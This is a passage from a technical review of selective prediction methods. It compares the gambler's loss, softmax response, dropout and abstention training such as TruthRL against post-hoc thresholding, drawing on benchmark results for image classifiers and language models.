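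A win rate doesn't show how large the wins are, and it favors new scores over new losses. A researcher can compare two scores, such as dropout and softmax response, on the same trained network, so the seed affects both, but a new loss requires training a separate network. Suppose refinement varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a new loss raises its average by 0.01. A network trained with that loss will beat an ordinary one only 64% of the time, while a score that adds 0.01 on every network will win every trial. The 60 trials also come from only six tasks, so the result on a seventh task is less certain than the interval suggests.

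The pairwise penalty did not clearly beat softmax response in these trials. Gu and Hopkins write that it "shows promise", because it did better with batches of 16 than with batches of 8. They infer that it would need batches of at least 32 to be the better choice, but their graphics cards did not have enough memory to test this. The inference is plausible, since a small batch contains few right-wrong pairs and Xin and colleagues did use batches of 32, but it is an extrapolation from two batch sizes.

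The improvement with larger batches could also come from a stronger penalty, since a larger batch strengthens the penalty at the same λ if the code sums over pairs. In that case, a user with little memory could strengthen the penalty by raising λ instead. Gu and Hopkins also trained for six epochs instead of the original three, on half as much data, which may have left fewer errors to penalize.

They also tested the deep abstaining classifier of Thulasidasan and colleagues, which is closely related to the gambler's loss. They gave it two extra epochs for warm-up and found that its settings made little difference. It ranked answers better than a random score would, but they describe only Monte Carlo dropout as a significant improvement on softmax response.

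For this classifier, they used the highest class probability as the confidence score, skipping the abstention output when it was the largest. According to a footnote, they also tried 1 minus the abstention output as the score and got poor results. So the abstention output was a poor guide to which answers to withhold, whatever its effect during training. They did not test the gambler's loss, which combines the abstention output with the true class in a different way, so this is only indirect evidence about that loss.

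### Unfamiliar and adversarial text

In *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022) examined how far the advantage of dropout extends. They used 17 datasets covering inference between sentences, duplicate questions and paraphrases, and question answering. They trained BERT-base in batches of 32 and tested it on data like the training set, on data from other sources, and on adversarial data that other researchers had written to cause model errors. Their results show how strong a baseline the gambler's loss and the pairwise penalty have to beat, although they tested neither method.

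Monte Carlo dropout lowered the AURC by an average of 0.28 on familiar inference data and by 0.08 on data from other sources, but raised it by about 1.75 on adversarial paraphrases. (These figures must be in hundredths, since an AURC cannot exceed 1.) Varshney and colleagues explain that each run with dropout active is inaccurate on adversarial paraphrases, so averaging the runs makes the confidence worse. No method beat softmax response consistently and by a considerable margin in all three settings.

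These numbers are consistent with the 60 trials, because a method can win about three times in four and still gain very little on average. Dropout was the best method for detecting duplicates but did less well on inference, so its win rate also depends on the mix of tasks. That may explain why Xin and colleagues found the variance score worse than softmax response, since with average gains this small, a handful of runs on a few tasks could favor either method.

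Some of the methods used held-out data to train a second model to predict whether the first model's answer was right. This worked best on a set of inferences about dialogue, where the first model was right in 94% of its "entailment" answers and 91% of its "contradiction" answers, but only 76% of its "neutral" answers. The second model's inputs included the predicted label, and it learned to rate "neutral" answers as less likely to be right. Softmax response can't make this correction because it applies one threshold to all classes. A version of the second model that used the text itself as input, instead of a few summary features, did worse than softmax response in nearly every case.

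Label smoothing slightly improved the AURC in most of the tests on familiar data, whereas it did harm in Xia and colleagues' tests on ImageNet. They attributed the harm to poorly learned inputs, and a pretrained language model may have fewer of these, at least on a test set that resembles its training data.

A score can also use information that softmax leaves out. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025) describes the hybrid score of Vazhentsev and colleagues (2023), which combines softmax response with an estimate of how dense the training data are around an input. It reportedly does best on ambiguous tasks. Because it is a different way of scoring answers, it is an alternative to both training losses and isn't evidence for or against them.

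### The gambler's loss on six image datasets

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) report the most informative test of the gambler's loss in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They tested it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and three harder datasets: iWildCam (animals photographed by camera traps), BREEDS (ImageNet photographs in 13 broad classes) and CAMELYON (tissue samples that may contain tumours). They began every gambler's-loss run with cross-entropy, as Ziyin and colleagues recommend, and used validation data to choose the payoff separately for each dataset and confidence score.

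They scored networks trained with the gambler's loss by the abstention output and, separately, by the highest class probability after averaging 50 runs with dropout. The second score allows a direct comparison with ordinary networks scored the same way. The averaged probabilities also determine the answer, so dropout can change accuracy as well as ranking. Each cell gives the AURC, multiplied by 1,000, and then the refinement.

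| Dataset | Ordinary network, softmax response | Ordinary network, dropout average | Gambler's loss, dropout average | Gambler's loss, abstention output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 62.3 / 0.891 | 52.6 / 0.902 | 54.8 / 0.900 | 101 / 0.802 |
| BREEDS | 8.19 / 0.938 | 7.79 / 0.943 | 7.05 / 0.943 | 11.0 / 0.926 |
| CAMELYON | 10.1 / 0.892 | 6.93 / 0.906 | 4.30 / 0.924 | 4.08 / 0.926 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 / 0.874 | 67.0 / 0.875 | 66.3 / 0.879 | 89.8 / 0.821 |
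| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 / 0.937 | 5.23 / 0.941 | 5.29 / 0.942 | 5.39 / 0.934 |
| SVHN | 4.85 / 0.929 | 4.75 / 0.930 | 4.63 / 0.931 | 5.68 / 0.913 |

The figures are averages over five runs, except for BREEDS (two) and CAMELYON (ten, because its results are unstable). The table doesn't report spread or significance tests, so differences in the last digit are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

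The abstention output was worse than plain softmax response on four of the six datasets, sometimes by a wide margin. On CIFAR-100 the two kinds of network were almost equally accurate (75.2% and 75.1%), so the increase in AURC from 70.2 to 89.8 came from worse ranking.

With the dropout average as the score, the gambler's loss had a lower AURC than ordinary training on four datasets and a higher one on two. Refinement hardly changed except on CAMELYON. On BREEDS, the AURC fell by 9% while refinement stayed the same, because accuracy rose from 92.4% to 92.9%. This gives some support to the idea that the loss improves the classifier more than the ranking, though there were only two runs.

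The payoffs chosen in validation suggest that the loss had little effect in these cases. On every dataset, the chosen payoff was higher for the dropout average than for the abstention output, such as 20 against 12 on CIFAR-100 and 10 against 2.2 on BREEDS. On CAMELYON, which has only two classes, the payoff was 10, and a gambler who knew the true probabilities would keep no reserve at that payoff. So the class probabilities tended to work best at the payoffs that least encouraged abstention.

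CAMELYON is the only dataset where the gambler's loss clearly succeeded on familiar data, but it is also where the loss failed most badly on unfamiliar data. On samples that differed from the training data, such as those from other clinical sites, the AURC was 151 for ordinary networks and 273 for gambler's networks, both with the dropout average. Accuracy was 73.6% for ordinary networks and 65.2% for gambler's networks. Using the abstention output instead lowered the gambler's networks' AURC to 218, which was still worse than that of the ordinary networks.

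The abstention output had a small advantage on images unlike anything in the training set. When Jaeger and colleagues showed images of house numbers to convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, the abstention output had the lowest AURC of the 12 scores they tried, 520 against 533 for softmax response. Overall, they concluded that no published method beat the softmax baselines across a realistic range of conditions.

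They also found that a careless implementation can make softmax response perform worse. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so different probabilities very close to 1 can round to exactly 1 and can no longer be ranked. For a large pretrained image network on CIFAR-10, refinement was 0.859 at the usual 32-bit precision and 0.949 at 64-bit. A new method could appear to improve the ranking by nine points just by avoiding the rounding.

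### Forty-four datasets and significance tests

Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 methods on 20 image and 24 tabular datasets. They either retuned each method or gave it the settings of a closely related one. When retuning, they tried 20 configurations and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy among those that reached the target coverage. This procedure treats the methods alike, but it selects for accuracy rather than ranking, so it may choose a payoff that is poor for abstaining.

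To put easy and hard tasks on the same scale, they divided each selective risk by the risk of a classifier that always predicts the most common class on the same answered inputs. The resulting relative error is 0 for a perfect classifier and 1 for one that only matches this baseline.

| Method | Two classes, 99% coverage | Two classes, 70% coverage | More classes, 99% coverage | More classes, 70% coverage |
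|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 0.488 | 0.363 | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| Ten networks, averaged softmax | 0.485 | 0.365 | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| Gambler's loss | 0.615 | 0.564 | – | – |

On two-class tasks, the gambler's loss was the worst of the 18 methods. With more classes, it was not among the best two or the worst two, and the main text gives figures only for those four. Most of the gap on two-class tasks was already there at 99% coverage, where the networks abstain on almost nothing, so that part came from the networks being less accurate.

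The payoff may be the cause. Ziyin and colleagues needed a warm-up for every payoff on their two-class dataset. A warm-up that is too short, or a payoff outside the useful range of 1 to 2, would do the most damage on two-class tasks.

The small fall from 0.615 to 0.564 understates how well abstaining worked, because the trivial classifier also improves as coverage drops. In seven of the two-class datasets, a rare class made up at most a quarter of the examples. On these, classifiers trained with the gambler's loss abstained on rare-class inputs so often that, at 70% coverage, the rare class's share of the answered inputs was only 0.413 times its share of all inputs.

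Suppose the rare class makes up 20% of the data and a model gets 8% of all inputs wrong, a relative error of 0.4. If abstaining cuts the rare class to 8.3% of the answered inputs and the selective risk is 3.3%, the relative error is still 0.4, even though the actual error rate has more than halved. But the bias against the rare class is itself a problem. Most of the methods shared it, and 11 of the 18 fell below 0.5 at that coverage. A bank that screened loans with such a classifier could end up sending most of its unusual applicants to human review.

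Pugnana and colleagues ranked the methods on each dataset, then used the Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differed at all and the Nemenyi test to compare methods in pairs. At each coverage, between 8 and 14 methods were statistically indistinguishable from the best. The gambler's loss was one of nine methods that ranked significantly below the best at least once. Self-adaptive training, which also has an abstention output, was not one of the nine, so the extra output alone can't explain the poor result.

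These tests use one training run per method and resample the test set 100 times, so they account for random variation in the test set but not in training. Pugnana and colleagues accept this limitation because repeating the training would have required too many resources. They also scored self-adaptive training and SelectiveNet with softmax response as an alternative, but did not do this for the gambler's loss, so their results for it always reflect both the training and the abstention output.

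### The gambler's loss as a baseline for a newer method

The largest gap between the two scores appears in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (Mishra, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a competing method. The method trains a SelectiveNet with an added penalty that keeps its selection score close to its softmax response. The paper compares it with networks trained with the gambler's loss on CIFAR-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of car models. Each cell gives the error rate (in per cent) when the abstention output decides which answers to withhold, and then when softmax response does.

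| Coverage | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22.4 / 22.4 | 20.8 / 20.8 | 39.4 / 39.4 |
| 90% | 19.3 / 17.0 | 19.3 / 15.4 | 33.4 / 34.2 |
| 70% | 16.1 / 9.0 | 18.9 / 9.6 | 26.2 / 23.0 |
| 50% | 13.5 / 4.4 | 18.9 / 6.2 | 21.8 / 14.4 |
| 10% | 9.5 / 1.1 | 17.5 / 2.0 | 15.6 / 7.3 |

On ImageNet-100, using the abstention output to withhold half the answers lowered the error rate by only two points. Using softmax response instead lowered the same networks' error rate by almost 15 points. The standard deviations are mostly below half a point, so chance does not explain the difference.

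Of the first 10% of answers that the abstention output withheld on Stanford Cars, 93% were wrong, compared with 86% for softmax response. On ImageNet-100, the figures were 34% and 69%. So on Stanford Cars, the abstention output was good at picking out the most doubtful images but poor at ranking the rest.

Mishra and colleagues blame overfitting, which they saw in the training curves. A badly chosen payoff is another possible cause, since high payoffs also hurt performance at low coverage in Ziyin and colleagues' tests. The 2026 article does not state the payoff, so readers cannot tell whether the baseline was well tuned.

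Another gap is that the article reports error rates for ordinary networks only at full coverage, so it doesn't show whether softmax response works better after training with the gambler's loss than after ordinary training. Even the effect on full-coverage accuracy is unclear for CIFAR-100, where ordinary training has an error of 22.27% and the gambler's loss has 21.70% in one table but 22.39% in another. On ImageNet-100, the gambler's loss has the lower error, 20.78% against 21.80%.

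With softmax response, the gambler's networks were competitive even with the new method. At 50% coverage on Stanford Cars, they had the lowest error of all, 14.4%, compared with 15.2% for SYNC using the same score. With the abstention output as the score, the same networks had an error of 21.8%, which on its own would have made them look uncompetitive.

### Which score suits which inputs

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, first posted in November 2025, compares how well 22 confidence scores work after each of several kinds of training. It trains small image networks with the gambler's loss and two other methods, using five seeds for each. It reports groups of scores that are statistically indistinguishable from the best, rather than a single best score.

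Scores based on class probabilities, including softmax response, were best at catching mistakes on images like those in the training set, after all three kinds of training. For images from other datasets, the best scores used the raw logits when the images were fairly similar to the training set and the network's internal features when they were very different. Training with the gambler's loss changed some details, such as bringing two scores based on distances and residuals in feature space into the leading group for the most dissimilar images.

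This bears on Ziyin and colleagues' argument that the benefit of their loss comes from the features the network learns. The study measured how tightly the features of each class clustered and how well the clusters lined up with the network's final layer. It then correlated differences in this geometry between networks with differences in which scores performed best. The correlation was 0.37 for the gambler's loss and 0.62 and 0.63 for the other two methods. So the geometry gives some indication of which score to use, but a weaker one after training with the gambler's loss. These tests compare scores within each kind of training, so they don't show that features learned with the gambler's loss are better than ordinary ones.

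### Where the results conflict

Ziyin and colleagues found that the abstention output and softmax response rejected almost the same points, but later comparisons found large gaps between them. The gaps seem to depend more on the task than on the architecture. When Jaeger and colleagues used VGG-13, the abstention output slightly beat ordinary softmax response on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but did much worse on CIFAR-100, which has 100. When they used ResNet-50, the abstention output was excellent on CAMELYON but poor on BREEDS and iWildCam.

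More classes allow higher payoffs, which leave more room for hedging between similar classes, and this hedging can misorder the abstention output. That fits the pattern except for the poor result on SVHN, which has only ten classes.

The number of classes can't explain why the two studies disagree about the gambler's loss on two-class tasks. These tasks were its worst cases in Pugnana and colleagues' benchmark, but CAMELYON, also a two-class task, was its best case in Jaeger and colleagues' study. Jaeger and colleagues tried only payoffs of 2.2 or more, all outside the range that the theory allows for two classes. Their CAMELYON result is therefore not evidence of how the loss behaves at the payoffs its inventors recommend. It also comes from a single dataset with unstable results, whereas the benchmark averages over many datasets.

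Researchers disagree about which metrics to report. Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC as the main score because a ranking score can improve when a loss adds errors that are easy to detect. Gu and Hopkins want refinement reported as well. For the abstention output on CIFAR-100 and iWildCam, both AURC and refinement got much worse, so the choice of metric makes no difference.

Batch size remains the leading possible explanation for the differing results with the pairwise penalty. Xin and colleagues reported gains from what appear to be single runs with batches of 32, while the ten-seed study used batches of at most 16. To tell whether the smaller batches had too few pairs or the reported gains came from lucky runs, the comparison would need ten seeds at batch sizes of 32 or more, with λ retuned for each size.

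## Experiments that separate better answering from better abstaining

Comparing a finished method with an ordinary network doesn't show whether an improvement comes from better answers or from better ranking of inputs by confidence. Researchers can separate the two by keeping a trained network fixed and changing only the confidence score. Because the answers stay the same, any change in selective risk must come from the ranking. Researchers can also make two systems answer the same share of inputs, then count how many errors each avoided by answering differently and how many by abstaining.

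### One network, two scores

*Towards Better Selective Classification* trained networks on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using the gambler's loss, SelectiveNet and self-adaptive training, with three seeds for each. It ranked each network's answers twice, once by the method's own score and once by softmax response. For networks with an abstention output, it applied softmax to only the 100 class logits, which removes the automatic agreement between the two scores.

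The table compares the gambler's loss with ordinary training. Each figure is the error rate among the answered images.

| Coverage | Ordinary network, softmax response | Gambler's loss, softmax response | Gambler's loss, abstention output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14.32% | 13.49% | 13.49% |
| 90% | 8.96% | 8.11% | 8.42% |
| 80% | 4.99% | 4.52% | 5.21% |
| 70% | 2.83% | 2.58% | 3.30% |
| 60% | 1.70% | 1.71% | 2.14% |
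| 50% | 1.08% | 1.31% | 1.55% |
| 30% | 0.60% | 0.96% | 1.09% |
| 10% | 0.20% | 0.53% | 0.80% |

At 80% coverage, training with the gambler's loss lowered the error rate by 0.47 points when predictions were ranked by softmax response. Ranking the same networks' predictions by the abstention output instead raised it by 0.69 points. The complete method, which combines the gambler's loss with the abstention output, therefore had an error rate 0.22 points higher than an ordinary network's, despite being more accurate at full coverage (86.51% against 85.68%). At 70% coverage, its error rate was 0.47 points higher. The gain in accuracy outweighed the loss in ranking only at 90% coverage and above.

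Higher accuracy explains more than half of the gambler's networks' improvement under softmax response. They made 5.8% fewer errors than the ordinary network at full coverage. If that reduction had applied equally at every coverage, the ordinary network's error would have fallen from 4.99% to 4.70%, while the gambler's networks reached 4.52%. The accuracy gain is uncertain because there were only three gambler's networks, and they varied by about half a point between runs.

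The advantage disappears at lower coverage. When the networks answered half the images, those trained with the gambler's loss had an error rate of 1.31% even with softmax response, compared with 1.08% for ordinary networks. ImageNet has 50 evaluation images per class, so these rates correspond to about 33 and 27 errors among 2,500 answers. Chance could easily produce that gap, but the result doesn't support the idea that the loss makes the most confident answers more accurate.

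Softmax response also helped the other two methods. At 80% coverage, it cut SelectiveNet's error rate from 6.00% to 4.47% and self-adaptive training's from 5.20% to 4.46%. When all three methods use this score, their error rates differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, although they train in quite different ways. The researchers conclude that the methods perform well because their classifiers generalise better, and they advise training with one of these losses but using softmax response in place of its score. Their advice about the score is better supported than their advice about the loss.

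Changing the score can't fix a network that answers badly. SelectiveNets trained for 10% coverage got 99% of their answers wrong with either score, the same error rate as always guessing one of the 100 classes.

CIFAR-10 is an exception, since the abstention output did slightly better there than softmax response on networks trained with the gambler's loss. At 70% coverage, its error rate was 0.30% against 0.43%, or 21 errors against 30 in 7,000 answers. The paper gives a spread of 0.00 for all these figures, so they probably come from a single network. Even so, they are consistent with Ziyin and colleagues' observation, also on an easy task, that the two scores reject much the same inputs.

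At half coverage, the penalty for using the abstention output was 0.24 points here but almost 13 points for Mishra and colleagues' networks, which were also trained on 100 ImageNet classes. A gap this large probably reflects something specific to how those networks were trained.

### Why the abstention output ranks worse

*Towards Better Selective Classification* offers the explanation that a separate abstention output or selection head has its own parameters, which can fail to generalise even when the classifier does well. The model may then abstain when the classifier is confident and correct, or answer when the classifier's confidence is low. The paper shows photographs that illustrate both mistakes, but only for SelectiveNet, whose selection head is more separate from its classifier than an extra logit is. SelectiveNet also gained the most from rescoring.

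Hedging could also explain why rescoring helps. At payoffs above 2, hedging in the ideal outputs of the gambler's loss can misorder the abstention output, even without any failure to generalise. In the earlier example with a payoff of 2.2, it misranked inputs with class probabilities of (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and (0.80, 0.10, 0.10). Softmax response over the rescaled class outputs ranks them correctly, giving 0.51 to the first input and 1 to the second, which is safer to answer.

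For payoffs of 2 or less, however, the ideal calculation fails the test because it would make the rescaled softmax response useless. Real networks would then have to be far from this ideal, perhaps because they memorised training images, for the score to work as well as it did. The paper doesn't list the payoff among its training settings, so readers can't tell which part of the calculation applies.

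Results with different numbers of classes are some evidence against hedging as the main cause. The researchers also trained on seven ImageNet subsets with 25 to 175 classes. At 70% coverage, softmax response beat the abstention output on all seven, but its advantage did not grow with the number of classes. It was largest with 50 classes, at 0.55 points, and only 0.08 points with 150 and 0.15 with 175. More classes should offer more chances to hedge, so if hedging were the main cause, the advantage should have grown, unless the payoff or the similarity of the classes also changed.

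Self-adaptive training provides another check, because it has an abstention output but a different loss. Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, give each training example a target t for its labelled class y and minimise

loss = −t × log p_y − (1 − t) × log p_abstain

The target t starts at 1 and stays there for the initial epochs. With the default setting, each later epoch replaces it with 0.9 × t + 0.1 × p_y. If the network keeps giving the labelled class a probability of 0.3, the target falls to 0.93 after one epoch and 0.54 after ten, and by then the loss pulls the abstention output towards 0.46. The gambler's loss splits its target between the same two outputs, but it calculates the split from the network's current outputs instead of their history.

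This loss does not reward hedging in the same way, because the two outputs have separate logarithms. Suppose the targets settled at the true class probabilities q. The ideal abstention output would then be

1 − (q₁² + q₂² + … + qₘ²)

For the two inputs above, this gives 0.51 and 0.34, in the right order. Rescoring nevertheless helped self-adaptive training about as much as it helped the gambler's loss at 80% coverage (0.74 points against 0.69), though only about half as much at 70% (0.38 against 0.72). So an abstention output can rank inputs poorly without the gambler's kind of hedging. Poor generalisation is a reasonable explanation, though hedging may add to the problem for the gambler's loss.

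An experiment that requires no retraining could identify the likely cause. Adding p_abstain/o to the top class output undoes the hedging in the ideal case. If this combined score performed as well as softmax response, hedging would be the likely cause. If it did no better than the abstention output, the likely cause would be the parameters that produce that output. The paper doesn't report this score.

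Huang and colleagues' own tests do not separate better answering from better abstaining. At 80% coverage, their error rate on CIFAR-10 was 0.67%, against 0.66% for the gambler's loss. On cats and dogs it was 0.15% against 0.46%, or about 6 errors against 18 in 4,000 answers. The two methods had nearly the same error at full coverage on each dataset, so the gain on cats and dogs would have to come from better ranking of which images to answer. But Huang and colleagues copied the gambler's results from the original paper, and the cats and dogs dataset has no fixed test set, so the two methods may have been tested on different images.

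### Making a network more confident

Penalties on confident errors rest on the idea that networks trust their wrong answers too much. One experiment in *Towards Better Selective Classification* went the other way and trained networks to be more confident about everything. It added a term to the loss of self-adaptive training,

loss + β × H(p), where H(p) = −Σ pₖ × log pₖ

H is the entropy of the outputs. It is highest when all outputs are equal and zero when one output is 1, so minimising it raises confidence whether the answer is right or wrong. The ImageNet100 experiments used a β of 0.01.

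With softmax response, the selective error rate fell from 4.46% to 3.90% at 80% coverage and from 2.33% to 1.81% at 70%. Full-coverage error fell only from 13.58% to 13.18%, which would account for about 0.1 points of the improvement at either coverage, so the ranking of inputs by confidence must have improved too. With the abstention output, the selective error rate fell much less, from 5.20% to 5.03% at 80% coverage and from 2.71% to 2.61% at 70%.

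The effect was less consistent on other datasets. On Stanford Cars, full-coverage error fell from 37.7% to 32.5%, so better answers accounted for much of the gain. Results on that dataset also varied by more than two points between runs. On Food101, a set of photographs of dishes, the term made no difference at 70% coverage and lowered error from 1.06% to 0.96% at 50%.

The researchers think that the term separates the confidences more clearly, and that the much larger weight on the main loss ensures that right answers benefit first. The gradient is consistent with this. With two classes, the entropy term pushes the winning logit's lead Δ up by

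β × p × (1 − p) × Δ

where p is the confidence. Before multiplying by β, the push is 0.10 at a confidence of 0.6, 0.22 at 0.8 and 0.05 at 0.99. Answers that are already fairly confident therefore pull away from those that are close to guesses. With a β of 0.01 each push is tiny, though, and a stretch that kept every input in order would not change the ranking at all. The benefit must come from effects that build up during training. The paper tested the term only with self-adaptive training, so it may not help an ordinary network or one trained with the gambler's loss.

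### Equal coverage in language models

Abstention training teaches language models that answer questions in free text when to write "I don't know". The alternative is to let the model answer every question and withhold answers whose confidence scores fall below a threshold. The two approaches are hard to compare because a model trained to abstain usually answers a fixed share of questions, and a model that answers fewer questions tends to make fewer errors. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore adjusted the threshold until both models answered the same share of questions.

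Their main example of abstention training is TruthRL. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several responses to each question and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. A right answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This is positive when p is above one half, so an ideal model would answer whenever it was more likely to be right than wrong. That is Chow's rule with an abstention penalty of 0.5. If abstaining earned r instead of 0, the cut-off would be (1 + r)/2, so rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 should produce cut-offs of 25% and 75%.

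Trained models did not follow these incentives closely. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with all three rewards on nine combinations of model and dataset. Coverage varied by less than 5 points in eight of them. In a wider test, coverage stayed near 100% with an abstention reward of −1 and dropped abruptly at −0.9, even though at that reward an ideal model would still answer any question it had more than a 5% chance of getting right.

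The reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, may be responsible. It compares the rewards of responses to the same question and, in its standard form, divides the differences by the rewards' standard deviation. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, this division makes GRPO encourage abstention equally whether its reward is −0.9 or 0.5. Once every response to a question is an abstention, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from that question. Training with the gambler's loss can stall in a similar way when the model assigns nearly all the probability to abstaining.

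### Splitting the gain into its sources

To find out where an abstention-trained model's advantage comes from, Zhang and colleagues compare its responses with the answers the same model gave before training. Let r₀ be the starting model's error rate, c the coverage and N the number of questions. Let g be the number of errors that training corrected minus the number of right answers that it spoiled. Finally, let d be the share of abstentions that were deserved, meaning that the starting model got those questions wrong. Then

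selective risk = r₀/c − g/(cN) − ((1 − c)/c) × d

The formula gives the exact error rate among the answers. It takes the number of original errors, subtracts those that training corrected and those that the model avoided by abstaining, and divides by the number of answers.

Suppose a model would get 40 of 100 questions wrong if it answered them all. It abstains on 30, including 24 (80%) that it would have gotten wrong. The other 16 errors are among the 70 questions it answers, so its selective risk is 16/70, or 23%. If training also corrects a net five of those 16 errors, the risk falls to 11/70, or 16%. Better abstention alone would achieve the same reduction only if 29 of the 30 abstentions were on questions the model would have gotten wrong.

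One weakness of this split is that it classifies abstentions by the model's old answers. If training would have taught the model the right answer to a question it used to get wrong, abstaining on that question still counts as deserved.

The experiment covered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions, which the models answered from memory. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholding several scores on the untrained starting models. With the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, 59.47% of abstentions were deserved. The share rose to 74.84% with a score that came from asking the model whether its proposed answer was true and taking the probability it assigned to "True". Semantic entropy did best. To compute it, the model generates ten more answers, and a program groups them by meaning and measures how widely they disagree. With this score, 84.64% of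 abstentions were deserved, slightly more than TruthRL's 84.29%.

TruthRL's advantage therefore came from better answers. Its answering gain was positive in all nine settings and averaged 5.07% of the questions it answered. Thresholding has no such gain because it doesn't change the answers. Zhang and colleagues note a parallel with *Towards Better Selective Classification*, where the benefit of special training also seemed to come more from a better classifier than from its way of abstaining.

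At low coverage, a small difference in the rate of deserved abstentions can matter a lot, which is easy to miss in averages. On PopQA, which has many questions on obscure topics, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B with TruthRL answered only a fifth of the questions, so it abstained four times for every answer. Semantic entropy's rate of deserved abstentions was 1.04 points higher, which lowered its selective risk by about 4.1 points. This more than cancelled TruthRL's 1.2-point gain from better answering.

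TruthRL requires less computation per question than semantic entropy, which needs ten extra answers to each one. But a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activations whether its answer is right, did almost as well as semantic entropy with much less computation. Thresholding the starting model's scores to match TruthRL's coverage gave an average selective risk over the nine settings of 31.46% with the probe and 31.29% with semantic entropy.

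### Training for accuracy, then thresholding

If TruthRL's advantage comes from better answering, a model trained only to answer well should be able to match it. In TAPS ("Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select"), Zhang and colleagues train the model with a reward of +1 for right answers and −1 for everything else, then withhold answers whose confidence falls below a threshold. The user can change the coverage by moving the threshold.

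The experiments compared TAPS with TruthRL and two other kinds of abstention training. R-Tuning fine-tunes a model to follow each answer with a statement that it is sure or unsure, based on whether the model got that question right before fine-tuning. UCPO uses reinforcement learning with the same three outcomes as TruthRL, but it uses the current batch of responses to calculate the value of abstaining, to prevent the collapse in coverage. Each row of the table gives the average selective risk over the nine settings at the coverage of the abstention-trained model.

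| Abstention training | Its own risk | Starting model, semantic entropy | TAPS, semantic entropy | TAPS, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98% | 23.61% | 22.83% | 20.86% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0.5 | 28.08% | 31.40% | 27.46% | 25.95% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward 0 | 26.93% | 31.29% | 27.39% | 26.04% |
| TruthRL, abstention reward −0.5 | 27.33% | 30.97% | 26.97% | 25.88% |
| UCPO | 31.96% | 24.63% | 25.53% | 22.55% |

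Abstention training with R-Tuning and UCPO gave selective performance 5.4 and 7.3 points worse, respectively, than thresholding the original model with no further training.

The results against TruthRL were closer. TAPS with the probe had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons and was 1.5 points better on average. This advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where TAPS won all nine comparisons by an average of 5 points. On the other two models, it won eight of 18 and was 0.3 points worse on average. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so the overall difference between TAPS and TruthRL is not well established. TAPS is useful because it does about as well as the best abstention training and lets the user choose the coverage.

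They also combined the approaches on Qwen3-8B by fitting a probe to the answers that TruthRL chose to give. On TriviaQA, the combination did about as well as TAPS. On the other two datasets, it sometimes did better at low coverage, but TAPS did better near TruthRL's full coverage. Abstention training may therefore help a model that already has a good score, but the combination can't answer more questions than TruthRL alone.

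### When accuracy training weakens the confidence signal

TAPS depends on the confidence score still ranking answers well after the accuracy training, and sometimes the score does not. Accuracy rose by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every setting. But on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scores based on the model's own probabilities or sampled answers often lost much of their ranking quality. Zhang and colleagues measured this quality as refinement, with ties counting half. The probe kept more of its ranking quality because they refitted it after the training.

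Refinement can fall because a model has corrected errors that were easy to flag, so these drops do not necessarily mean that selective performance got worse. AURC improved in 28 of 36 combinations of model, dataset and score, often where refinement fell. In the other eight, the gain in accuracy did not make up for the weaker ranking.

The Llama results are the best evidence in this study for training a model to abstain. With Llama, TruthRL had lower risk than TAPS with semantic entropy in seven of nine comparisons, and lower risk than TAPS with the refitted probe in five. A model that learns to abstain during training may have an advantage where ordinary training damages the usual confidence signals, but using the refitted probe removes most of that advantage.

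### Answers that are confident and wrong

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, found a more general weakness in confidence signals: confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. They tested five language models before and after this training on 22,267 factual questions. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. For Qwen3-8B, these errors rose from 50 to 1,768.

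Confident right answers also became more common, but confident errors increased much faster. Among Qwen3-8B's answers with confidence above 0.95, the share of errors rose from 2.6% to 25.6%. A user who kept a threshold set on the original model would then have gotten about one wrong answer in four.

Further thresholding helped only a little. Huang and colleagues took the answers that two assistant models gave with confidence above 0.95 and withheld the least confident fifth. Accuracy rose from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral-7B and from 73.8% to 79.3% for the Qwen model. A confidence score that ranked every wrong answer below every correct one would have raised both to over 92%. About 38% of the answers withheld for Mistral and 48% for Qwen were wrong, compared with about 26% for withholding answers at random. Zhang and colleagues use the same measure.

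These figures cover only the part of the score range where most errors have already been filtered out. Mistral-7B answered 41.6% of all the questions correctly. When only answers scoring above 0.95 were kept, it answered about a quarter of the questions, with about 75% accuracy. Thresholding therefore removed many errors, but the remaining answers were still not highly reliable.

Sampling did no better on these errors. When Huang and colleagues generated ten further answers to the questions that the models had got confidently wrong, 68.4% of the errors recurred. The refinement of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 for the original models to 0.51 for the assistants, barely better than chance. This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues, who found semantic entropy to be one of the best scores for models of the same kind. The results probably differ because Zhang and colleagues ranked all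 the answers, whereas Huang and colleagues concentrated on confident ones, for which repeated answers tend to agree whether or not they are right.

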